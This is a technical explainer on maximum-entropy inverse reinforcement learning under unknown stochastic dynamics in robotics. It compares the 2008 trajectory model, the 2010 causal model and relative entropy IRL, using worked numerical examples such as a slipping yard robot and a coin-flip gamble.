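# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with unknown stochastic dynamics in robotics

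## Learning a reward from demonstrations when actions can fail

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from recordings of its behavior. It outputs a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a robot can then plan or train to collect as much reward as possible. Roboticists use it because people can often demonstrate a task more easily than they can program it. A learned reward can also work in settings other than the one it was learned in. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-legged robot whose builders recovered a cost function for footstep planning from expert demonstrations, which let the robot plan its steps on different terrain.

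Inferring the reward is harder when actions can fail. Suppose an operator steers a wheeled robot across a yard many times a day. A short path runs over wet concrete beside a ditch, and a long one goes around. The operator nearly always sends the robot the long way. The operator may dislike the short path itself, perhaps because it passes under office windows and the robot is loud, or may only expect the wheels to slip there. The choice of route looks the same in both cases, but on a dry day the robot should take the long path in the first case and the short path in the second.

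### States, actions and three kinds of randomness

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s (for the robot, its position and speed), a set of actions a, and a transition function T(s′|s,a), also called the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s,a) and a discount factor γ below 1, so a reward received one step later is worth γ times as much. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions produced by an expert, such as a person or another robot. Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer the reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning takes as given when searching for a good policy.

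Randomness can enter a recording at three points. Transition noise is randomness in the outcome of an action, as when the robot steers straight ahead but slides left. Random action choice comes earlier, when an operator facing the same yard twice takes the detour once and the short path the other time. Sensor error comes later, when the robot is on dry ground but its position estimate places it on wet ground. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats sensor error separately, with one equation for how the state evolves and another for how the state produces measurements.

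An exercise in the same book isolates transition noise. A drone flies past a storm towards a goal on a 20-by-20 grid. With some probability, the storm pushes it in a random direction instead of the commanded one. That probability is 1 at the eye of the storm and falls with distance like a bell curve, to about 0.3 in the corner where the drone starts. The student can compute the best flight plan because the exercise gives the formula for the storm. Real robots have no such formula, and Gammelli and colleagues list friction and contact among the effects that are hard to model accurately.

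### The soft Bellman equations

An expert who always takes the single best action gives little away. As Rolland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, such a policy shows which action has the highest expected value and nothing about how far behind the others are. Maximum-entropy methods assume a softer expert, who picks better actions more often but not always. Formally, the expert maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the equations that the best policy then satisfies. With the weight on entropy set to 1, they are:

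Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first two are the soft Bellman equations. Q is the long-run value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the transition function. V is the value of a state, and the log-sum-exp formula makes it a smoothed maximum of the Q-values. The third equation defines the soft-optimal policy, which gives every action some probability. The log of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values, so the expert takes an action about 7.4 times as often as one whose Q-value is 2 lower. A larger weight on entropy makes the action probabilities more even, and with a weight close to zero the expert almost always takes the best action.

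Economists reached the same formulas from a different starting point, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. The economists assume that a person always picks the best action but responds to temporary preferences the observer cannot see, so choices that look random need not be mistakes. In robotics, the same policy comes from the maximum causal entropy model of 2010, which agrees with the maximum-entropy trajectory model of 2008 when transitions are deterministic.

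### Running the equations backwards

Taking logs in the third equation gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replacing Q by its definition and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

V here need not be the expert's actual value function. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V, the reward on the left makes π the soft-optimal policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only n(k−1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free values, one V for each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same family of rewards and then defines one canonical member by least squares. Without some such extra rule or assumption, the reward is not identifiable, even with unlimited demonstrations and exact knowledge of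 the transition function.

This freedom is a form of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can pick any function Φ of the state, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition, and leave the optimal policy unchanged. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state, which the agent's actions cannot affect. Setting Φ = −V turns the shaping term into V(s) − γV(s′), and averaging over next states gives the extra terms in the formula above. They also showed that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other kind of addition (apart from rescaling the reward) will preserve the optimal policy.

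An observer can estimate log π by counting actions and can choose V freely, but computing E[V(s′)], the average over next states, requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

Made-up numbers for the yard illustrate how much the slip probability matters. Suppose the operator picks the detour 88 times in 100, which puts its Q-value 2 above that of the short path. The detour has a reward of −3 for the time it takes, both routes end at a gate with value 0, and the ditch has a discounted value of −10 for the work of hauling the robot out. The detour's Q-value is then −3, so the short path's must be −5. If the robot slips with probability p, the short path's Q-value is its reward minus 10p, so its reward is −5 + 10p. An observer who assumes that wheels never slip gets −5 and concludes that the operator likes the short path less than the detour. At p = 0.2 the two paths have the same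 reward. At p = 0.4 the short path's reward is −1, and the operator would usually take it on dry ground.

Cao and colleagues note that if every action keeps occurring in every state, the observed frequencies of the outcomes converge on the true transition function. But an expert who avoids a risky action leaves few outcomes from which to estimate its risk. In 100 crossings the robot takes the short path about 12 times, and at p = 0.4 it slips in about 5 of those. Three or seven slips would also be plausible, and would give inferred rewards of −2.5 and +0.8 respectively.

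The relevant probabilities are the ones the expert believed. Economists usually assume that these match the real probabilities. They call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong.

### What "unknown dynamics" can mean

Papers use the phrase for at least three different situations, and a method built for one may be useless in another.

If the robot has no transition model but can run more trials, it can test a candidate policy in the yard or in a simulator. Trials in the yard draw next states from the real transition function, so averages over them can estimate E[V(s′)] without explicit transition probabilities. But policies perform worst early in training, when the robot may drive into a ditch and suffer expensive damage. A simulator avoids that damage, but it is itself a model and contains whatever errors its author introduced.

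In other cases the engineer knows everything about the dynamics except a few error rates. The drone exercise would be such a case if the student knew the grid and the effect of each command but had to estimate how often the storm overrides a command. A modest number of observations may be enough to estimate these rates, but only if the model has the right structure. If the robot slips in two different ways and the model allows for only one, more data will not correct the model.

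In the most restrictive case, the learner has only a fixed data set of recorded transitions (state, action, next state) and cannot run new trials. It may fit a transition function to them or use the recorded next states directly, but either way it has little data on actions the expert rarely took. Any claim about those actions must rely on an assumption, such as that an action has similar effects in similar states.

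### Four ways to score the result

Researchers in this field report success in at least four ways, which can give very different results for the same method: the error in the reward, the match with the expert's actions, the return of the resulting policy, and performance after the dynamics change.

Reward error is the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Computing it requires the true reward, which experimenters usually have only when they wrote it themselves. Reward error also doesn't reliably predict differences in behaviour. Two rewards that differ only by shaping can be arbitrarily far apart and still produce the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards that differ for only a few state-action pairs may lead to considerably different behaviour.

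Action match measures how often the learned policy does what the expert would do. One version counts the states where the two prefer the same action. Another compares their full probability distributions over actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second version and measures error in the reward's parameters separately. Counting states can hide serious failures because, as *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) acknowledges, a wrong action in a critical place can be disastrous. For example, a robot that copies the operator in 99 states out of 100 scores well even if its one wrong turn takes it into a ditch.

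Scoring the learned policy by its return under the true reward avoids this. Arora and Doshi define inverse learning error as the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned one. Most users want a small gap, but it is weak evidence about the reward. Gammelli and colleagues give a short proof for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as time spent or distance from the ditch. If a policy's feature expectations (the average totals of those features along its trajectories) lie within ε of the expert's, then its return lies within ε of the expert's for every set of weights of length at most 1, so the learner can match the expert's return this closely without identifying the expert's weights.

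The hardest test of a learned reward is performance after the dynamics change, and for many robots it is the test that matters. A method can do perfectly on the other tests and still fail this one, as the reward log π(a|s) shows. Setting V to zero everywhere gives this reward, which can be computed from action frequencies without a transition function. Rawat and Rust use it as an example of a wrong reward that fits behaviour perfectly. Suppose the true slip probability in the yard is 0.4. Then log π gives the short path −2.13 and the detour −0.13, while the true rewards are −1 and −3. While the ground stays wet, a robot trained on log π matches the operator's choices exactly and earns the same return. Once the ground dries, the operator switches to taking the short path 88% of the time, for an average true reward of about −1.24 per crossing. The robot still takes the detour 88% of the time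 and averages −2.76, because its learned reward includes the risk of slipping on wet concrete.

This is consistent with the result of Ng, Harada and Russell, whose shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. Their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts when the dynamics change, unlike a table of rewards r(s,a) that includes the term's averages under the old dynamics.

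Letting the reward depend on the next state makes it harder to identify. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward only up to potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among possible next states that keeps each action's average the same. On the wet path, +9 for getting across and −16 for slipping averages −1, as does −11 for getting across and +14 for slipping. Demonstrations on wet ground would be the same under both rewards, but on dry ground the short path is worth 9 under the first and −11 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that, in general, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can take any average value in the new one.

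Extra assumptions can rule out this worst case. For rewards r(s,a), Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations generated with the same reward under two sufficiently different transition functions determine that reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust also cite results showing that some predictions about changed environments hold for every reward that fits the data, so a learner can sometimes predict the new behaviour correctly without identifying the true reward.

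## Two maximum-entropy models and how they treat transition noise

The maximum-entropy trajectory model of 2008 and the maximum causal entropy model of 2010 give the same results when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are stochastic, the two may yield very different rewards from the same demonstrations, even if both use the correct transition function. The 2008 model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, including the random outcomes of actions, while the 2010 model assigns them only to the expert's choices.

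### The trajectory model

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what Pittsburgh taxi drivers cared about when they chose a route. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and assumed that a driver's reward was a weighted sum of these. Many probability distributions over routes have average counts that match those of the recorded trips. Ziebart et al. chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would imply preferences that the counts do not support.

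Write P(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ and f(τ) for its feature totals. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) while the average Σ P(τ) f(τ) equals the demonstrators' average and the probabilities sum to 1. The usual method attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a vector θ for the features and a number λ for the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

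and therefore

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, so θ·f(τ) is the total reward R(τ) of the trajectory. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. To fit θ, an algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators collect more of than the model predicts, lowers the weight of the others, and repeats until the averages match.

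So far chance plays no part. In a noisy world an expert chooses actions and cannot choose a trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with this by imagining that all the luck falls in advance. An outcome sample o fixes the next state for every action in every state. Once o is fixed the world is deterministic and the formula above applies, so averaging over the possible samples gives

P(τ) = Σₒ P(o) · [1 if τ fits o, otherwise 0] · exp(R(τ)) / Z(o).

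This sum is generally intractable. To get around that, they assumed that transition randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that Z(o) is the same for every o. Z then moves outside the sum, and what remains inside is just the probability of the transitions along τ:

P(τ) ≈ exp(R(τ)) · ∏ T(s′|s,a) / Z.

The taxi experiment did not test this approximation because the road network was deterministic, meaning that a driver who turns into a street ends up in that street. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This result is good evidence for the deterministic formula only.

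### The causal model

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) dropped the earlier assumption that random transition outcomes are drawn in advance. An agent acting at time t knows the states up to t but not the later ones. They therefore maximised causal entropy, the expected sum over time of −log π(a|s), which measures how unpredictable each action is given only what the agent knew when choosing it.

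Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the ordinary entropy of a whole trajectory gives an agent a bonus for actions with unpredictable results, even if the results are bad. This is because ordinary entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions.

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy whose feature expectations match those of the demonstrations, with the transition function held fixed. The Lagrange multipliers again become the reward weights. At the optimum, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the sum of the reward the agent expects from then on and the entropy it expects from its later choices. Defining V as the log of the normalising constant gives the soft Bellman equations of the previous section, without the discount factor.

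The algorithm solves this recursion backwards from the last time step, where Q equals the reward. It then runs the resulting policy forward through the transition function, compares the expected features with the demonstrated ones, and adjusts the weights. Gleave and Toyer show that these adjustments also increase the likelihood of the demonstrated actions. Maximizing likelihood also allows rewards that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks, although the original entropy argument does not cover them.

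A robot that runs indefinitely has no last time step, and its entropy could add up to infinity. *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning* (Bloem and Bambos, 2014) discounts both the future entropy and the features to be matched. This restores the discount factor γ to the equations, and an algorithm must find values of Q and V that satisfy them in every state at once. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) uses this discounted causal model for adversarial training.

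All of this takes the transition function as an input. The 2010 derivation also requires that some policy can match the demonstrated features. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey say this follows if the demonstrated averages and the model's averages both come from the supplied transition function, so a wrong transition function can make matching impossible. Suppose the yard robot from the previous section slid into the ditch five times during the demonstrations, but the engineer's model leaves out wheel slip. If a feature counts visits to the ditch, no policy in that model can match it.

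If the transition function is correct, the causal model is guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case log loss (a penalty for giving low probability to what the agent then did) of any method that predicts actions from past states. The worst case is taken over all behaviour consistent with the demonstrated averages. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey generated five deliberately imperfect demonstrations, each 100 time steps long, of a simulated helicopter trying to hover under known noisy dynamics. The best controller under the learned cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true cost function. Feature matching guarantees this even if the two cost functions differ.

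### A gamble with even odds

A one-step example shows how much the two models can differ. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives +3 or −3 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0.

The trajectory model gives the safe trajectory a weight of exp(1) = 2.72. It gives winning the gamble ½ exp(3) = 10.04 and losing it ½ exp(−3) = 0.02, for a total of 10.07, so the risky action has a probability of 10.07 / 12.79 = 0.79. The causal model averages the payoffs before taking the exponential. This gives the risky action a weight of exp(0) = 1 against 2.72 for the safe one, and therefore a probability of 0.27.

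Only part of the 0.79 comes from the approximation. Under the full 2008 formula, the expert takes the gamble 88% of the time when it is going to win and 2% of the time when it is going to lose, which averages 0.45. Even this is too high for an expert who cannot see the future. The approximation raises the average further because it treats Z(o) as constant, although Z(o) is 22.8 if the gamble wins and 2.8 if it loses.

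The same behavior implies different safe payoffs under the two models. If an expert takes the risky action 27% of the time, the odds are 2.72 to 1 in favor of the safe action. The gamble's payoffs are known, but the safe payoff must be inferred. In the causal model, it must exceed the gamble's average of 0 by log 2.72 = 1, so the inferred payoff is 1, which is correct. In the trajectory model, exp(safe payoff) must equal 2.72 times 10.07, so the inferred payoff is 3.31.

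That is more than the reward for the risky action when it succeeds. If an engineer later made the risky action always succeed, the expert would take it 88% of the time, but a robot trained on the trajectory model's reward would still choose the safe action more than half the time.

The same thing happens in the yard. With a slip probability of 0.4 and a penalty of 10 for the ditch, the true reward of the short path was −1, and an observer who assumed that wheels never slip inferred −5. The trajectory model infers about −4.5 even with the correct slip probability, because it treats the risk of slipping as a penalty of 0.5, whereas the operator counted it as 4. Measuring the slip probability for use in the trajectory model would therefore barely improve the inferred reward in this example.

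### Optimism about luck

The two models differ in one line of the recursion. In undiscounted form, the trajectory model replaces the average of V(s′) with the log of an average of exponentials:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log Σ T(s′|s,a) exp V(s′).

This value is never lower than the plain average, and it is nearly always higher, so the trajectory model tends to overvalue gambles. When the possible next states have similar values, the excess is about half the variance of V(s′). A gamble on ±0.5 has an excess of only 0.12, which may not matter, while the gamble on ±3 has an excess of 2.31. The approximation is therefore reasonable when slips only delay the robot briefly, but bad when they put it in a ditch.

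In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues describe the error as an agent "paying" to ignore chance. Moving the transition probabilities inside the exponential makes the weight of a trajectory exp(R(τ) + Σ log T(s′|s,a)), so an unlikely transition has the same effect as a negative reward. In the example, winning the coin flip carries a penalty of log 2 = 0.69, and the gamble is worth 3 − 0.69 = 2.31 in the trajectory model. After taking the risky action, the agent in this model wins 99.75% of the time.

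The trajectory model penalizes an unlikely transition by an amount that depends only on the transition's probability, regardless of the reward it leads to. Gleave and Toyer therefore warn that a high enough return can give a trajectory any likelihood, however improbable its transitions. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of 10, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.01 in the causal model and 3.1 in the trajectory model.

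When transitions are deterministic, each action has one possible next state, so the log cancels the exponential and the two recursions become the same. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two models also give whole trajectories the same probabilities. Each action's log probability is r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When these are summed along a trajectory, every V cancels except the one for the starting state, so the trajectory's probability is exp(R(τ)) divided by a constant. With a discount factor below 1, the equality holds for a modified likelihood in which later actions count for less.

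Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey compared the two recursions under noisy transitions. Three simulated agents chased and avoided each other on a four-by-four grid, and each agent's attempted moves succeeded with a known probability between 0.2 and 1. For each of six settings, they trained the models on five sequences of 40 time steps and used them to predict the actions in a sixth. The causal model's predictions were consistently better. The agents planned optimally over a randomly chosen number of steps, so neither model had generated the data. The researchers scored only the predicted actions and did not report whether either model recovered the agents' preferences.

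### A derivation without the approximation

The trajectory model has a better defence than the one it started with. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the 2008 argument for noisy transitions heuristic, and derive the same formula exactly. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) under p, and it is zero when the two are the same. Their reference q(τ) is the starting probability multiplied by the transition probabilities along τ, with no preference among actions. Among all distributions p whose feature expectations match the demonstrations, the one with the smallest KL(p‖q) is

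p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

This approach does not assume that transition randomness has a limited effect. Including a baseline policy in q gives relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning (2011).

The proof is correct, but it does not make the formula a good model of an expert. The minimisation ranges over every distribution on trajectories, including those in which the coin is no longer fair. Any such p implies some action probabilities p(a|s) and some transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), and the divergence splits accordingly:

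KL(p‖q) = −(causal entropy of p) + (expected total divergence of p(s′|s,a) from T(s′|s,a)).

An expert can affect the first term by choosing actions but cannot change the transition function. If p must keep the true transition probabilities, the second term is zero. Minimising what is left then means maximising causal entropy, which gives the 2010 model. The two models therefore solve the same problem, except that the trajectory model may also change the transition probabilities.

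In the gamble, it does so on a large scale. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 99.75% adds 0.68 to the divergence and raises the expected payoff from 0 to 2.99, so the payoff minus the divergence is again 2.31. This could be a sensible description of an agent who can improve the odds through effort, such as a driver who skids less when concentrating harder, but it is wrong for someone betting on a fair coin.

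The freedom to adjust the odds causes a second problem if the gamble's two payoffs are also unknown and each outcome has its own feature. The expert in the data wins and loses equally often, and the trajectory model can match this exactly only by giving both outcomes the same reward. This fit implies that the expert is indifferent between winning and losing, even though the expert actually gains 3 or loses 3. The causal model recovers the difference between the safe payoff and the gamble's average payoff, which is all that can be inferred from the expert's choices. It leaves the difference between winning and losing undetermined.

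Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms for the trajectory model compute its state frequencies only approximately when transitions are noisy. The 2008 algorithm computes action probabilities from the optimistic values but then simulates those actions with the real transition function. In the gamble, it predicts a win 39% of the time and a loss 39% of the time, whereas the model's formula gives 79% and 0.2%. Snoswell and colleagues give an exact algorithm and report that it learned rewards better than the approximate ones in their experiments. Because this algorithm computes the trajectory model exactly, it keeps that model's optimism.

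### The trajectory formula in current use

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a method for learning constraints on behaviour from demonstrations, and states that the non-causal maximum-entropy principle holds only for deterministic transitions.

Others still teach and use the trajectory form without the warning. In their 2026 robotics textbook, Gammelli and colleagues correctly limit the plain exponential formula to deterministic environments. They multiply it by the transition probabilities for stochastic environments, as in 2008, and present the result as the trajectory distribution without mentioning that it began as an approximation. A student who applied it to the book's drone-and-storm exercise would infer the preferences of a pilot who expects favorable wind.

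*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) says that the 2008 model handles randomness in the environment, but gives its formula without transition probabilities. One of the paper's tests is a grid world where a random action replaces the intended one 30% of the time.

The formula in a paper does not always show which model its method uses. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, introduce the causal model with its soft Bellman equations and then write the likelihood of a demonstration in the trajectory form, as though one followed from the other. Rusu and colleagues fit their reward by comparing the expert's trajectories with those of a policy, and they evaluate the learned rewards with soft value iteration, which uses the causal recursion. If their training code computes its policy the same way, their method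 is closer to the causal model than their formula suggests. The two models can be distinguished in code by how they handle the next state, since the causal model averages V(s′) and the trajectory model averages exp V(s′).

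## Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning: sampled trajectories in place of a model

Both maximum-entropy models use the transition function to predict the feature totals a robot would collect under a candidate reward. If the robot can run trials, the engineer can estimate those totals from recorded trials instead. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) presents an algorithm that does this without estimating transition probabilities. The algorithm takes expert demonstrations and a second set of trajectories from a policy the engineer chooses, which can be as simple as picking actions at random.

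### Staying close to a baseline

Let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when the robot follows some baseline policy in the real world, with all trajectories the same length. Boularias and colleagues look for the distribution P that minimises the KL divergence from this baseline,

Σ P(τ) log(P(τ)/Q(τ)),

while keeping every feature total close to the demonstrators' average f̂ᵢ:

|Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ.

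The 2008 model required an exact match. The tolerance εᵢ allows for the error in averaging only a handful of demonstrations. Boularias and colleagues propose setting it with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The tolerance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, and it can be very loose. For ten demonstrations of 40 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and a yes-or-no feature, 95% confidence gives a tolerance of about 13, although the feature's total cannot exceed 34.

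The multiplier method of the 2008 derivation, applied to this divergence, gives

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

As before, θ·f(τ) is the total reward R(τ). To find the weights θ, the algorithm maximises

g(θ) = θ·f̂ − log Z(θ) − Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|.

The last term penalises large weights. A feature keeps a weight of zero if the model already predicts its demonstrated average to within the tolerance. The function g is concave, so an algorithm can climb it step by step, and its slope in the direction of θᵢ is

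f̂ᵢ − Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ) − εᵢ sign(θᵢ).

The middle sum, which is the model's predicted total for feature i, is the only term here that isn't easy to compute, because both P and its normalising constant Z contain the transition probabilities.

Snoswell and colleagues point out that if the baseline picks every action equally often and all trajectories have the same length, the relative entropy model is the same as the 2008 trajectory model. The sampling method below can therefore also fit the 2008 model without a transition function. For trajectories of unequal length, they suggest a modified version but warn that differences in length may bias it.

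### Why the transition probabilities cancel

The baseline probability of a trajectory splits into two factors, Q(τ) = D(τ)B(τ). D(τ) is the probability of the starting state times the transition probabilities T(s′|s,a) along the trajectory. B(τ) is the product of the baseline policy's action probabilities. The engineer wrote the baseline policy, so they can compute B, but D is unknown.

Now the robot runs N trials under a sampling policy π. A trajectory turns up with probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of that policy's action probabilities. A plain average over these trials would describe π, not P. Importance sampling corrects this by reweighting each trial by how much more often it would occur under P:

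Σ P(τ) f(τ) = Σ D(τ)π(τ) · [P(τ) / (D(τ)π(τ))] · f(τ).

Substituting the solution for P into the bracket gives

D(τ) B(τ) exp(R(τ)) / (Z D(τ) π(τ)) = B(τ) exp(R(τ)) / (Z π(τ)).

D appears above and below the line because the same transition function governs both distributions, so it cancels. Z still has D inside it, but Z is also an average over the trials:

Z = Σ D(τ)π(τ) · [B(τ) exp(R(τ)) / π(τ)].

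Writing w(τ) for the quantity in this last bracket, the mean of w over the trials estimates Z, and the predicted feature total becomes

Σ w(τ) f(τ) / Σ w(τ),

with both sums running over the N sampled trajectories. Each weight depends only on the trajectory's reward and on ratios of action probabilities. If the robot samples from the baseline policy itself, those ratios equal 1 and the weight is just exp(R(τ)).

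In the gamble from the previous section, the safe action pays 1 and the risky one pays +3 or −3 on a coin flip. Suppose the robot tries each action 500 times and wins about 250 of its gambles. Each safe trial has a weight of 2.72, each win 20.09 and each loss 0.05, so the risky trials hold 79% of the total weight, which matches the trajectory model's answer. The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities, in this case the odds of the coin, because the sampled wins and losses already occur in the right proportions. If the robot takes the risky action in only 100 of the 1,000 trials, each risky trial counts 5 times and each safe trial 0.56 times, which again gives 79%.

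*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* misleadingly describes importance sampling here as a way of estimating the transition function, when the method only estimates averages over trajectories. The cancellation also depends on where the trials take place. If they run in a simulator, the trajectories follow the simulator's transition frequencies, which may differ from those the demonstrator acted under. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a robust version of the causal model for this mismatch.

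### A racetrack and a grid

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with transition noise. The first is a car race with 5,100 states, each combining a track position with one of 25 velocities. The driver can accelerate or decelerate along either axis, or do nothing. An attempt to change speed succeeds with probability 0.9 when the car is slow and 0.2 when it is fast, and otherwise the velocity stays the same. A car that tries to leave the track stops where it is. The true reward is 5 for reaching the finish line, −1 for driving off the track and 0 otherwise.

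The learner received ten demonstrations and a varying number of trajectories from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. The baselines included maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a transition function estimated from random trajectories. The researchers scored each learned reward by computing its optimal policy with the true transition function and measuring that policy's average true reward. This keeps errors in policy learning out of the comparison, but an engineer with a real robot would need further trials to find the policy.

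Both maximum-entropy methods learned a reward close to the true one, and the resulting policies drove almost optimally. A method that copied the expert's action in the nearest demonstrated state needed about 100 demonstrations to do as well. Another, based on the older maximum margin planning method, had to relearn a policy by trial and error at every update and performed poorly because it had too few samples.

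The race was an easy test of reward learning. The three features were an indicator for the finish line, an indicator for leaving the track and a constant. Over trajectories of equal length, the constant adds the same amount to every total and cancels out of the weights, so there are only two numbers to learn. The true reward is exactly a weighted sum of these features, so the shaping ambiguity described in the first section could hardly arise.

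The second task is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. A move succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The goal in the upper-right corner has a reward of 1, and each of the other cells has a reward of −1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. Trajectories last 100 steps and start from random cells. The learned-model baseline missed the goal reward, and its policies earned an average of zero. An agent moving at random would average about −0.33, so the baseline presumably learned to avoid some of the cells with negative reward. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning found a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories.

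The learned model's two results differ because it had less to learn on the racetrack. There, Boularias and colleagues gave it the possible next states for every action, so only the success probability was missing. Every race also began on the same line, and a few trajectories covered the states that mattered. On the grid, they attribute the model's inaccuracy to the random starting cells. The grid has 10,000 combinations of cell and action, but ten trajectories supply only 1,000 steps. Errors in the model cause errors in the reward because the algorithm compares demonstrated visits with predicted ones. For example, if the model overestimates how often the goal is reached by chance, the predicted visits can match the demonstrated ones without any reward at the goal.

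The grid result therefore counts against a model with a separate entry for every cell, but not against models in general. Moves work the same way in every cell of this grid, so an engineer who knew that could pool all 1,000 steps and estimate the success probability to within about 0.03.

Ten random walks were enough for the sampling method, even though they would seldom reach one particular corner, since a walk of 100 steps typically ends about 10 cells from its start. If a feature marks the goal and no walk reaches it, the feature's total is zero in the samples but positive in the demonstrations. The algorithm keeps raising the goal's weight as long as the difference exceeds the tolerance, so the weight has the right sign, but its size depends on when the algorithm stops. Measuring the policy's return would hardly reveal an error in the size, because an agent heads for the corner whether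 the goal is worth 1 or 10.

### Ball-in-a-cup

In the third experiment, the player swings a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. Boularias and colleagues left out the model-based methods because they considered the toy's dynamics too hard to model accurately. They recorded 17 human attempts with motion capture, filtered the recordings to fit their simulator, and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. The reward had 290 features, made up of 29 measurements, such as the distance and angle between ball and cup, each repeated for ten overlapping periods of the movement.

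The players' true reward was unknown, so the researchers measured performance by counting catches. They slightly altered the other seven recordings so that the ball missed the cup, then used them as starting points for a local search that optimised the learned reward. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the resulting movements caught the ball every time in all three runs. The maximum-margin method needed more samples.

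The learned reward was good enough to turn a near miss into a catch. But one of the 29 measurements was whether the ball was in the cup, which is also the test criterion. A reward that put a large weight on that feature and got the others roughly right could pass the test, especially with a search that began close to a human swing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can produce successful behaviour in a continuous task, but weak evidence that it recovered what the players were trying to optimise. Unlike in the other two experiments, the difficulty comes from complicated dynamics rather than a known chance of failure.

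### The cost of random trials

The engineer must know the sampling policy's action probabilities, because they appear in every weight. A log of another person's driving does not include them. The policy must also sometimes take each action that the fitted model would take, which for a physical robot can mean trying dangerous actions at random. Osa and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the method needs many sampled trajectories but does not have to learn the dynamics.

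On long tasks, the number of trajectories needed can become impractically large. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions 40 times, the better action always earns 2 more units of reward, and no choice affects later ones. The fitted model takes the better action 88% of the time, or about 35 times in 40, while a random policy takes it about 20 times. Among 1,000 random trajectories, the best will contain about 30 better actions, and its weight will be nearly 500 million times that of a typical one. A few trajectories then have almost all the weight, and the estimated number of better actions is about 30 instead of 35.

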